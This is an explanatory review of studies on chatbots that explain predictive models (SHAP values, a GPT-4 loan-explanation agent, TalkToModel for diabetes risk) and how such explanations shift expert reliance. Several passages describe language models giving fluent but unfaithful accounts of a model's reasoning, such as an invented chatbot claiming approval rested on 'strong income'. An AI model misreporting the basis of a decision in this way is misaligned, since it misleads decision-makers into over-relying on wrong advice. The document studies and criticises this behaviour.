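# How explanations delivered by a chatbot affect expert decisions, and whether trust in the model can be told apart from trust in the chatbot

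## The model, the chatbot and how reliance on them is measured

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates an outcome from data about a case, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient has a certain disease. In many settings, a loan officer or doctor sees the estimate as advice and decides whether to follow it. The most accurate models tend to be too complicated for that person to inspect, and often for specialists too, so researchers in explainable AI have built methods that compute why a model gave a particular prediction. These methods mostly produce numbers and charts. Newer systems add a chatbot, usually a large language model (a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it), which turns the numbers into ordinary sentences and in some versions answers questions about them.

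Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that the EU's AI Act treats credit scoring, education and employment as high-risk uses, and that its Article 86 entitles people affected by a decision to a clear explanation of the part the system played in it. The same explanation can also reach the expert who makes the decision, in which case the issue is whether it improves the decision.

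### One loan application

Suppose a bank uses a model that reads three facts, or "features", about each loan applicant (credit history, income and loan amount) and gives a score between 0 and 1. One applicant scores 0.70, and the model recommends approval. An explanation method then calculates how much each feature moved the score, and a chatbot uses those figures to write a few sentences for the loan officer. The bank now has two systems that can go wrong in different ways, since the model can misjudge the applicant and the chatbot can misdescribe how the model reached its score.

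The usual calculation is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from game theory. SHAP starts from a base value, the average score the model would give if it knew nothing about this applicant, and divides the distance between that base and the actual score among the features. Suppose the base is 0.60. The division might come out like this:

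$$0.60 + 0.25\ \text{(credit history)} - 0.05\ \text{(income)} - 0.10\ \text{(loan amount)} = 0.70$$

Credit history carried the application. Income and loan amount both pulled the score down.

These values take some work to compute, because the effect of one fact depends on which others the model already has. A clean credit history might lift the average score by 0.30 if it comes first, by 0.25 if the model already has either income or loan amount, and by only 0.20 if it has both. SHAP averages over every order in which the facts could arrive. Three features can arrive in six orders. Credit history comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two, so its SHAP value is the plain mean of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, which is 0.25. For any feature *i* the general formula is

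$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's average score when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in that score when *i* is added. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

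Lundberg and Lee showed that among explanations that add up feature contributions, only SHAP values have three properties together. The base and the contributions sum to the model's actual output, a missing feature gets zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before regardless of the other inputs, that feature's value does not fall. Going through every group of features quickly takes too much computation as features are added, and common shortcuts treat features as independent, which income and loan amount seldom are. SHAP values also describe the model, not the borrower. If the model relies on credit history for a bad reason, the SHAP value shows how much it relies on credit history but not that the reason is bad.

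### A fluent sentence that is false

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested a set-up in which the language model receives a description of the data, a note on what SHAP values mean, the applicant's details alongside those of accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the cut-off, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. For one refused applicant in an old German credit dataset, the resulting text listed the length of the loan first, which was 48 months compared with an average of around 18 among approved applicants. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) instead let users ask for the explanations they wanted. Their chatbot offered SHAP and four other explanation methods, one of which finds the smallest change to an applicant's profile that would reverse the prediction.

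Suppose the invented bank's chatbot writes that the model recommended approval "mainly for strong income". This is wrong about the model, because income lowered the score and had the smallest effect of the three features. Yet the sentence reads well and gives the sort of reason that banks give.

A program that has the SHAP figures can catch this error. The checking procedure in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract from the text each feature's rank in importance, the sign of its effect, and any value given for it. It then compares these with the SHAP input and reports every mismatch, which for the income sentence would be the rank and the sign.

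The sentence is plausible but not faithful. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reports what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to keep the two apart. In one of their examples, which is close to the bank's arrangement, a separate component trained on human-written explanations writes text about a model's decision. Plausibility dominates in that case, and nothing guarantees faithfulness. A chatbot with SHAP figures in its prompt is more likely to be faithful, but nothing forces it to stick to those figures.

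They also pointed out that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Many evaluations overlook this. If the bank asks its loan officers to rate the quality of the income sentence, their ratings measure plausibility, and the sentence may score well even if it is unfaithful.

Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would follow the model more often when it was right and do better at their task. Yet none of the highlights would reflect anything the model did. They admit the case is contrived, but it shows that an experiment on decisions can establish that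 an explanation is useful without establishing that it is faithful.

Explanations are approximations that lose some information, so they can't be expected to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore preferred to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. In the bank's case, SHAP approximates the model and the chatbot approximates SHAP's output. A chatbot that reproduces every SHAP value correctly is faithful to SHAP, but it also repeats any errors in how SHAP represents the model.

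### When the chatbot explains its own answer

Another arrangement looks much the same on the screen. A doctor describes a patient to a chatbot, asks whether the patient has heart disease, and gets an answer with reasons. Here the chatbot itself is the model, and there is usually no table of contributions to check its reasons against.

Researchers therefore need a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the same chatbot will answer about a slightly different case. If two patients differ only in age and the answer changes, a faithful explanation of the original answer should have mentioned age. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives a reason to want such a test, arguing that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over accurate ones.

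Which of the two arrangements is used also affects what a user is judging. A doctor who distrusts a chatbot that explains its own advice distrusts the source of that advice. At the bank, a loan officer who notices the false remark about income may think less of the model because of an error the chatbot made.

### Trust and reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier research on automation in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does with the advice. Either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice as the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general and reject a particular recommendation as mistaken. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes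 the same distinction, between a willingness to accept vulnerability (trust) and acting on the other party's advice (reliance).

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, asking for instance how far participants agree that the AI is trustworthy. They measure reliance by looking at participants' decisions. The evidence suggests that the questionnaire is only a rough substitute for observing decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on advice appropriately.

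### Counting reliance that helps and reliance that hurts

Users show appropriate reliance when they follow the model's advice if it is right and overrule it if it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

Agreement (how often the final decision matches the advice) and accuracy (how often the final decision is correct) are the easiest things to count, but neither measures the effect of the advice. A user who agrees with correct advice may already have known the answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the advice. They exclude cases where the initial answer already matched the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the participant relied on the advice or on their own judgment. They use two ratios to measure reliance in the remaining cases.

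RAIR, which He and colleagues spell out as relative positive AI reliance, covers the cases where the user was first wrong and the model right. It is the share of those cases in which the user switched to the correct answer. RSR, relative positive self-reliance, covers the cases where the user was first right and the model wrong, and is the share in which the user held firm:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases where only the model was right}} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{refusals of wrong advice}}{\text{cases where only the user was right}}$$

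Both run from 0 to 1, and a user with perfect judgement about the advice would score 1 on each.

An invented case shows why both are needed. A loan officer makes ten yes/no decisions with advice from a model that is right on seven. Working alone, the officer is right on four of those seven and two of the other three.

| Number of cases | Model's advice | Officer's initial decision | Officer's final decision |
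|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | right | right in all 4 |
| 3 | right | wrong | right in 2, wrong in 1 |
| 2 | wrong | right | wrong in both |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Before the advice, the officer and the model agree on five cases out of ten, four that both get right and one that both get wrong. Afterwards they agree on nine. The officer's accuracy stays at six out of ten, because the officer corrects two mistakes but makes two new ones. Someone who looked only at agreement would call this a success, or at least a sign that the officer had come to accept the system.

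RAIR is 2/3 and RSR is 0. In these cases, the officer is fairly good at accepting help but never keeps a correct answer when the model is wrong. Had the officer held firm in the two cases where only the officer was right, accuracy would have reached eight. Perfect discrimination would have given nine, and following every recommendation would have given seven, one more than the officer got. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the label "appropriate reliance" for a person and model who together beat the better of the two working alone. The officer does not meet that standard, and neither did the participants in their experiment.

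Studies define "over-reliance" differently. If it means any wrong final decision that matches wrong advice, the officer over-relied three times. Under Schemmer and colleagues' narrower definition, the officer over-relied twice, because in the third case the officer was already wrong before seeing the advice and the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the broader definition and ten used RAIR and RSR or similar measures, so over-reliance rates from different papers may not be comparable.

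The two-step procedure has its own drawbacks. People who have just committed to an answer may stick to it, which would lower RAIR. In many real jobs, people also have no chance to record a judgement before the advice appears. Another problem is that the scores can depend on very few cases, and the officer's RSR of 0 is based on only two decisions. To get enough cases of wrong advice, experimenters often make the model err more than it normally would. Schemmer and colleagues' model was right 86% of the time, but they picked sixteen items for each participant so that half the advice was wrong. People may behave differently in a clinic where the system fails one time in fifty. Much also remains unknown about experts, since 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used novices.

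### Two expectations about explanations

One hope is that explanations help experts see when advice is wrong. For example, a loan officer can discount a recommendation to approve a loan if the explanation says it was based on an income figure she knows is out of date. The competing expectation is that explanations persuade experts whether or not the advice is right, because any reason makes the system look competent. An explanation can do this by being plausible, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

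RAIR could rise under both expectations, but RSR should rise if explanations expose bad advice and fall if they merely persuade. An experiment that reports only how often people accepted good advice is therefore not enough to tell the two expectations apart.

Schemmer and colleagues included both possibilities in their hypotheses and did not predict which would hold. They had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model. For half of them, the words that had most influenced the model were also highlighted. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the conventional significance threshold (p = 0.05). RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Average trust scores barely differed (4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, on a seven-point scale). The researchers took the stable RSR as a sign that participants had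 not just become more compliant. That may be so, but an experiment of this size could miss a modest fall in RSR, and the result does not support the idea that explanations help people catch errors.

Other results suggest persuasion. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting good advice than explanations based on features alone did (a higher RAIR), but worse at resisting bad advice than no explanation did (a lower RSR). This is similar to the pattern in the invented loan officer's decisions.

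*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested prose more directly, by comparing advice with and without natural-language explanations. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, and the paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. Making people more likely to follow advice in general will improve the overall score whenever the advice is mostly right.

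Whether such a push is harmful depends partly on how much trust the user starts with. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) accepts from earlier work that supportive prose explanations cause over-reliance, because readers believe what sounds plausible without checking it closely. But it proposes showing these explanations when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that this would reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance.

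## Loan decisions with a chatbot that explains a credit model

He and colleagues tested these two expectations in a setting much like the invented bank. They recruited 306 people online and asked each to judge ten loan applications with help from a model that was right on seven of them. Some participants saw only the model's recommendation. The rest could also look up explanations for it, either on a dashboard or through one of three chatbots. The most flexible chatbot ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since replaced.

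People given any of these explanations followed the model more often, including when it was wrong. Those who talked to GPT-4 kept the fewest correct answers when the model contradicted them. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people with no explanation.

### Ten applications, decided twice

Each application listed eleven facts about the applicant, including income, loan amount and credit history, in a table with a written description underneath. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, named the three features that had influenced them most, and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation, with any explanations provided to their group, and decided again. Each case therefore has the before-and-after pair of decisions needed to calculate RAIR and RSR.

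The researchers trained the model on four fifths of a public loan dataset using XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They picked ten cases from the remaining fifth, five of them creditworthy applicants. The model wrongly rejected two of those five and wrongly approved one of the others, which made it 70% accurate. It was highly confident in two of its three errors. In a pilot, 20 people working without advice got about 60% right, so the model's advice could help participants, but they would get three cases wrong if they always followed it.

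The five groups had 61 or 62 members each:

- No explanation. Participants saw the recommendation and nothing else.
- Dashboard. Participants had a page with a tab for each of five explanation methods and could open them as they liked.
- Rule-based chat. The researchers wrote all of this chatbot's messages in advance. Users clicked buttons to choose a question, read the answer and could then choose another. They had to see at least two different explanations before moving on.
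- Steered chat. This was the same chatbot, adapted to bring up the three features the user had named in the initial decision.
- GPT-4 agent. This chatbot accepted any typed question and composed its own answers.

### The explanation methods, and how GPT-4 called them

All four explanation interfaces used the same five methods. Besides SHAP, there were four that answer other questions about the same model:

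- A partial dependence plot shows how one feature affects predictions in general. The program sets income, say, to one value for every applicant in the data, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. The resulting curve describes the model's overall behaviour, so it may not fit a particular applicant.
- MACE looks for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. For the invented applicant with a score of 0.70, it might report that the model would have recommended refusal if the credit history had been bad.
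- WhatIf lets users edit the profile themselves and see what the model predicts for the altered applicant.
- A decision tree presents the prediction as a series of steps, such as whether the applicant has a credit history and then whether income exceeds some amount. XGBoost adds up many trees, so a single path can only be a simplified account of how it reached its answer.

In the rule-based chat, each question triggered one of these methods, and the chatbot displayed the result with a standard message. In the GPT-4 version, the user typed a question and GPT-4 chose which of the five methods would answer it. The program then ran that method on the loan model, and GPT-4 wrote a reply based on the output. This took an average of 13 software requests per application.

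In principle, then, GPT-4 was putting computed results into words and had no need to invent reasons. But it may not always have reported those results correctly. He and colleagues were comparing interfaces, not evaluating the explanations themselves, so a mistake like the hypothetical chatbot's false remark about income could have reached users without anyone noticing.

The 61 people in this group sent GPT-4 a total of 1,946 messages, or about three per application. Around 40% were suggested questions shown on the screen. Most of the other intelligible messages were greetings, similar requests for explanations, or requests for an opinion, such as whether the chatbot thought the applicant was creditworthy. People who asked for an opinion were treating the chatbot as a second adviser. If GPT-4 answered by repeating the model's prediction, they got the same advice twice and may have counted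 it as two opinions.

### More agreement but no clear gain in accuracy

The table gives the average for each group. RAIR covers cases where only the model was right, and RSR covers cases where only the user was right.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Rule-based chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
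| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The groups differed significantly in agreement and RSR (p < 0.001 for both), but not in accuracy (p = 0.059). The difference in RAIR (p = 0.026) meets the conventional threshold of 0.05, but not the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. In follow-up pairwise comparisons, only the rule-based chat had a higher RAIR than no explanation. The evidence that explanations helped people accept good advice is therefore weaker than the evidence that they made people give in to bad advice.

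It is possible to work out where the extra agreement went. Each decision had two options and the model was right on seven cases, so accuracy and agreement together determine how many right recommendations (*r*) and wrong recommendations (*w*) the average participant followed:

$$r + w = 10 \times \text{agreement} \qquad r + (3 - w) = 10 \times \text{accuracy}$$

Without explanations, participants followed 5.3 of the seven right recommendations and 2.1 of the three wrong ones. With the GPT-4 agent, they followed 6.1 of the right ones and 2.8 of the wrong ones. They gained 0.8 of a case from good advice and lost 0.7 to bad advice, a net gain of 0.1. With the other three interfaces, participants followed about 2.6 of the three wrong recommendations.

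One would expect this if explanations mainly persuade. If the explanations had exposed the model's errors, *w* should have fallen, but it rose with every interface. Participants would also have done better, at 70%, by accepting every recommendation. The group with the rule-based chat came closest, at 67%.

It is harder to say how much of the damage came from the conversation itself. RSR was significantly lower with the GPT-4 agent than with the dashboard, but not significantly lower than with either of the other chatbots. RSR was also not significantly lower with those chatbots than with the dashboard. With the dashboard, which involved no conversation, RSR fell from 0.57 to 0.29, more than half of the total fall. The further drop to 0.11 with the GPT-4 agent could be due to the dialogue, GPT-4's prose, or both.

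Fatigue is another possible explanation, since tired participants would produce much the same numbers as persuaded ones. When the groups are ordered by time spent, RSR falls at every step, from 0.57 in the group that took 22 minutes to 0.11 in the group that took 62. The researchers paid £4 for an expected half hour of work, plus five pence for each correct decision. Someone who has already spent an hour has little reason to dispute the model's advice for another five pence. However, five groups are too few to establish that fatigue was the cause, and the slower interfaces also gave people more to read.

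### What participants understood, and whom they trusted

The tests that He and colleagues ran give little support to the claim in their published abstract that, compared with the dashboard, the chat interface "can bring about a better understanding of the AI system" and higher trust.

The hypothesis about understanding failed. When participants rated how well they understood the system, the dashboard, rule-based chat and steered chat groups did not differ significantly. The researchers also had a more objective measure, which compared the three features that participants named as their reasons with SHAP's ranking of all eleven. The feature with the largest SHAP value was worth 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1. They combined the points with a formula called nDCG, which gives more weight to features named earlier and divides by the best possible total. In its usual form, with *p*₁,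 *p*₂ and *p*₃ as the points for the three named features, the score is

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2/\log_2 3 + p_3/2}{11 + 10/\log_2 3 + 9/2}$$

A participant who named SHAP's top three features in order would score 1. One who named the top feature, then the fifth and the ninth, would score 0.78.

The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this measure than each of the other three groups with explanations. People with the GPT-4 agent called up SHAP significantly more often than people with the rule-based or steered chat did, so lack of exposure to SHAP does not explain why they did worse than those two groups.

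However, the measure is flawed because it records which features people based their own decisions on, which may differ from what they knew about the model. A participant who saw that the model relied heavily on credit history, and thought this a mistake, would understand the model well but could still get a low score. The measure therefore partly reflects agreement with the model, and it correlated at 0.47 with how often people followed the advice. This correlation makes the GPT-4 result more striking, because that group followed the model as often as any other but gave reasons that matched the model's least. They seem to have accepted its advice without adopting the reasons behind it.

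The hypothesis about trust did slightly better. The questionnaire measured reliability and competence, understandability and predictability, and general trust, but only the scores for understandability and predictability differed significantly between groups. They were higher with the dashboard, the rule-based chat and the steered chat than with no explanation, but neither chat scored significantly higher than the dashboard. He and colleagues count the hypothesis as partly supported because the two chats had marginally higher averages, which seems generous. Aishwarya's thesis, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, appears to describe the same experiment before the team added GPT-4. It states more plainly that dashboard and chat did not differ significantly in understanding, trust or reliance.

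Trust scores in the GPT-4 group tended to be lower than with the other explanation interfaces, though higher than with no explanation. The differences were not significant, so they may be noise. But one would expect higher trust scores from the group that gave in to wrong advice most often, especially since participants with higher trust scores tended to have lower RSR across the whole experiment (correlations of about −0.2). A bank that chose its interface by trust questionnaire would not have learned that people using the GPT-4 agent gave in to wrong advice most often. The group's trust scores may have been lower because some people marked down the chatbot while continuing to follow the model.

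### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations led people to overestimate how well they understood the model, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil, who introduced the term in 2002, found that laypeople rated their own knowledge of devices and natural phenomena lower after having to explain them. Researchers have since found the same effect with bicycles, crossbows and political topics. The illusion is stronger for how things work than for facts such as the names of capitals, procedures such as baking, or the plots of films.

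*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes four factors that psychologists believe contribute to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex things. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake being able to name a system's parts for knowing how it works. They find it hard to tell when an explanation of something complicated is complete, though they can easily tell whether they have named a capital city. Most people also rarely practise explaining complex things.

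People reading SHAP values can easily confuse knowing a model's parts with knowing its mechanism. Suppose a loan officer sees that credit history raised one applicant's score by 0.25. She knows that the model uses credit history and how much it raised this applicant's score, and she may feel that she also knows how credit history affects the model's scores in general. But the effect could be different for an applicant with another income or a larger loan, because SHAP gives each feature a single number that includes its interactions with other features.

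Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion directly, with 40 people in supervised sessions and another 107 online. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and with its features shaded by SHAP value. The data came from the same public loan dataset that He and colleagues later used. Participants thought they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

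The chatbot experiment included no such step. Participants rated their understanding once, at the end, and were not then asked to explain the model or predict what it would do. The researchers inferred the illusion from the over-reliance rather than measuring it, and they call it only a "potential cause". The doctoral dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) likewise says only that such interfaces "may induce" the illusion.

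Some of their data fit the idea. Participants who felt that the explanations had taught them more about the important features had lower RSR (a correlation of −0.29) and were no more accurate (0.05). But people inclined to trust technology could both rate the explanations highly and defer to the model, which would produce the same pattern. Participants' general propensity to trust did correlate with both felt understanding (0.34) and RSR (−0.19).

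Results were mixed for the more objective measure of understanding, which was how closely participants' reasons matched SHAP's ranking. Participants with closer matches were more accurate (a correlation of 0.33) and had higher RAIR (0.27), which fits the idea that real understanding helps where felt understanding does not. But they also had lower RSR (−0.30), meaning less resistance to the model's errors. These correlations are hard to interpret because the measure overlaps with agreement. The illusion is a plausible explanation, but so is the simpler one that people tend to accept a recommendation when they hear reasons for it.

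### Steering users to their own reasons

If explanations persuade users because they support the model's advice, one remedy is to have the system respond to the user's own view. The steered chat was designed to do this, based on a proposal called evaluative AI. He and colleagues quote a description of such a system as "providing evidence for and against decisions made by people". A loan officer inclined to approve an application would get points for and against approval and would have to weigh them. The researchers hoped that comparing their own reasons with the model's would make participants more critical of its advice.

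If a participant had named income as a reason for the initial decision, the steered chat would offer to show how income affects creditworthiness in general. If the participant asked for SHAP values, the chatbot would show them, comment on the values for the participant's three features, and offer a partial dependence plot for one of those features.

Steering made no significant difference to trust or appropriate reliance. Compared with the ordinary rule-based chat, RSR was slightly higher (0.26 against 0.23) and RAIR slightly lower (0.52 against 0.60). He and colleagues call the approach still promising, partly because participants who initially disagreed with the model ended up right a little more often (55% against 52%), but elsewhere they suggest that it caused under-reliance, because agreement and RAIR were lower. The differences are too small to support either interpretation.

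The experiment was also a weak test of evaluative AI, because participants still received a recommendation from the model. The chatbot directed them to features they had mentioned but did not set out a case for and against approving the loan. Steering also did little to change what participants looked at. Participants in both groups opened partial dependence plots about 14 times each, and their use of the other four methods did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a system that withheld its recommendation and argued both sides would do better or worse.

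### How far the results carry

The participants were people who take part in online studies for money, not loan officers. Their average age was 32, and more than three quarters had no background in machine learning. He and colleagues chose loans partly because laypeople can make sensible judgements about them. But a loan officer has seen many applications, may know which facts on a form tend to mislead, and has to answer for bad loans. That might make her more willing to overrule the model, or it might make no difference if she is busy and the chatbot's reasons sound like the ones she would give.

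The results for GPT-4 need more caution than the others. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses (recorded them before collecting data) only for the other four groups. They added GPT-4 as a follow-up and recruited people for it separately, rather than assigning participants at random between GPT-4 and the other interfaces. They had also chosen the sample size to detect medium-sized effects among four groups, so they could easily have missed a modest difference between two chatbots.

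RSR is calculated from very few decisions. The model made three errors, and participants could hold firm against an error only if their initial answer was right, so each had at most three chances. If they did as well on those cases as the pilot group did overall, they had fewer than two chances each on average. Someone with a single chance scores either 0 or 1. Someone who was initially wrong on all three has no RSR, so the group average depends on how the analysis treats such people.

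Averaging over 61 people removes much of this noise. The number of wrong recommendations followed, which can be calculated without RSR, also rose from 2.1 to 2.8. So the increase in over-reliance is probably real for these ten applications. But everyone saw the same three errors, which may have been unusually easy to believe, and adding participants can't rule that out. *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the data and code, so other researchers could check whether a single application accounts for most of the fall in RSR.

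## Health workers questioning a disease-risk model through a chatbot

In He and colleagues' experiment, talking to a chatbot did little to improve the accuracy of loan decisions. The case for conversation is stronger when people want to find out what a model does. Suppose a nurse uses a program that estimates diabetes risk and wants to know why it flagged a patient. With a typical dashboard, she has to know which explanation method suits her question, find it, select the patient and interpret a chart. If the chart raises another question, she has to start again. With a chatbot she can ask directly, and the answer can be exact because a computer can run the model on any patient's record, including an altered one.

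*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced a chatbot that explains, in conversation, any model that sorts the rows of a table into classes, such as patients with and without diabetes. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in July 2023. Earlier prototypes had handled only particular kinds of explanation or model. The language models inside TalkToModel are now several generations old, but the approach began with its design, and later researchers have reused its parts.

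### From a question to a computed reply

In an invented exchange, a nurse asks TalkToModel how likely patient 293 is to have diabetes, and it gives the model's estimate, 64%. She then types, "What if her glucose were 20 lower?"

A language model first translates the sentence into a command. The command has to follow a fixed grammar, which consists of about two dozen operations and the names of the columns in the dataset. In the paper's notation, the result would be roughly this:

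`likelihood(change(prev_filter(conversation), glucose, 20, decrease))`

The innermost part interprets "her" by retrieving the last patient mentioned. The next part lowers the glucose value by 20, and the outermost part gets the probability of diabetes. The grammar accepts only numbers that appear in the user's sentence, which prevents the parser (the part that does the translating) from making up an amount. But it also means the nurse has to give one, because "What if her glucose were lower?" would leave the program with nothing to subtract.

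An ordinary program then runs the command. It copies the patient's record, subtracts 20 from glucose and passes the altered record to the model, which returns, say, 51%. The program inserts this number into a template the designers wrote in advance, producing a sentence such as "If glucose is decreased by 20, the model gives patient 293 a 51% chance of diabetes", so no language model writes any of the reply. Because the sentence repeats the condition, the nurse can see how the system interpreted her question.

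If the command is right, this reply is completely faithful to the model, which gives 51% for that record. But the model has only scored a record with a lower glucose value, so the reply doesn't mean that lowering the patient's glucose would cut her risk by 13 points.

Questions about why the model made a prediction are harder, because they need an explanation method, and methods can disagree. TalkToModel runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case. It then picks the explanation that does best on a test of faithfulness. The test adds random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction moves:

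$$\text{Fudge}(f,x,m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\bigr|$$

Here *x* is the patient's record, *f* is the model's probability, *m* marks which features to disturb, and *ε* is the noise. The program averages over 10,000 disturbances for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half of all the features, and adds up the scores. Disturbing the features that matter most should change the prediction most. However, the score depends only on which features an explanation ranks highest, so an explanation that correctly put glucose first but had the direction of its effect backwards would score just as well.

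The translation step is the weakest part. The researchers trained the parser on 20,000 to 40,000 automatically generated pairs of questions and commands, and they blocked any output that would break the grammar. Every command therefore runs, but it may be the wrong one. On 190 test questions about diabetes, which online workers had reworded from the researchers' originals, the best parser produced exactly the right command 76.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 84.4% when the combination of operations had appeared in training and 51.2% when it had not. Exact matching is strict, because different commands can sometimes give the same answer.

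### Finding answers faster

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel with 45 health workers, including doctors, pharmacists, dentists and psychiatrists. All but two knew nothing about machine learning beyond what they had read in articles. Another 13 participants were machine-learning professionals.

Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard with similar functions. The researchers randomised the order of the interfaces and which questions went with each. Participants had to find, for example, the model's estimate if patient 293's body mass index fell by five, how a feature ranked in importance for one patient, or how many people the model had wrongly predicted to have diabetes. They could also choose "could not determine".

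| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, TalkToModel | ML professionals, dashboard | ML professionals, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row is the product of the other two. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Among the health workers, 82% found TalkToModel easier, 84% found it faster, 78% were more confident in their answers and 73% said they would be more likely to use it. The professionals also found it easier and faster, but only seven of the 13 said they would be more likely to use it. One professional said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

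These differences are large, and they can't be due to one group being more able, because each participant tried both interfaces. But the questions suited a chatbot, since each had an answer that a program could compute, often with a single command. Two questions about the most important features for one patient accounted for 47% of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard, where answering them meant opening the right tab, selecting the patient and ranking the features. Much of the gain therefore came from sparing people the search, which doesn't show that they understood the model better. To test understanding, the researchers could have taken both interfaces away and asked participants to predict the model's output for a new patient.

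After each question, participants also rated how much they trusted the interface "to understand machine learning models". The health workers' ratings of TalkToModel rose from "somewhat agree" to "agree" over the five questions. The professionals trusted the two interfaces about equally, although they got every answer right with one and just over three in five right with the other. Neither result shows whether people came to trust the diabetes model itself. Slack and colleagues warn that making models easier to question could create "a false sense of trust" in them.

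### Nurses and a diabetes dashboard with a chat panel

TalkToModel performs poorly on questions unlike those in its training data. In *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) kept a small version of TalkToModel's parser and added a general-purpose language model. A program measures how close each question a user types is in meaning to the questions the parser supports. If it is close enough, the parser handles it. Otherwise, the general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, receives the question along with the patient's values, the chart on the screen and the last three exchanges, and writes a free-text answer.

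The 30 participants were 23 nurses, two physicians, two paramedics and three people in other health roles. Most had specialised training in diabetes, and 27 saw diabetes patients at least weekly. The researchers could not verify participants' professions but did test their knowledge of diabetes. Participants first compared two patients and decided, without the chatbot, whose condition was more critical. They then used the chatbot to ask follow-up questions about one patient's risk assessment, and later examined which features influenced a prediction and what steps might reduce a patient's risk. They could ask the chatbot anything as they worked, and averaged about 17 interactions each. About 30% of the questions were about the model's assessment, such as why it had flagged a patient as high risk. Another 23% were requests for recommendations, and 21% were about particular features.

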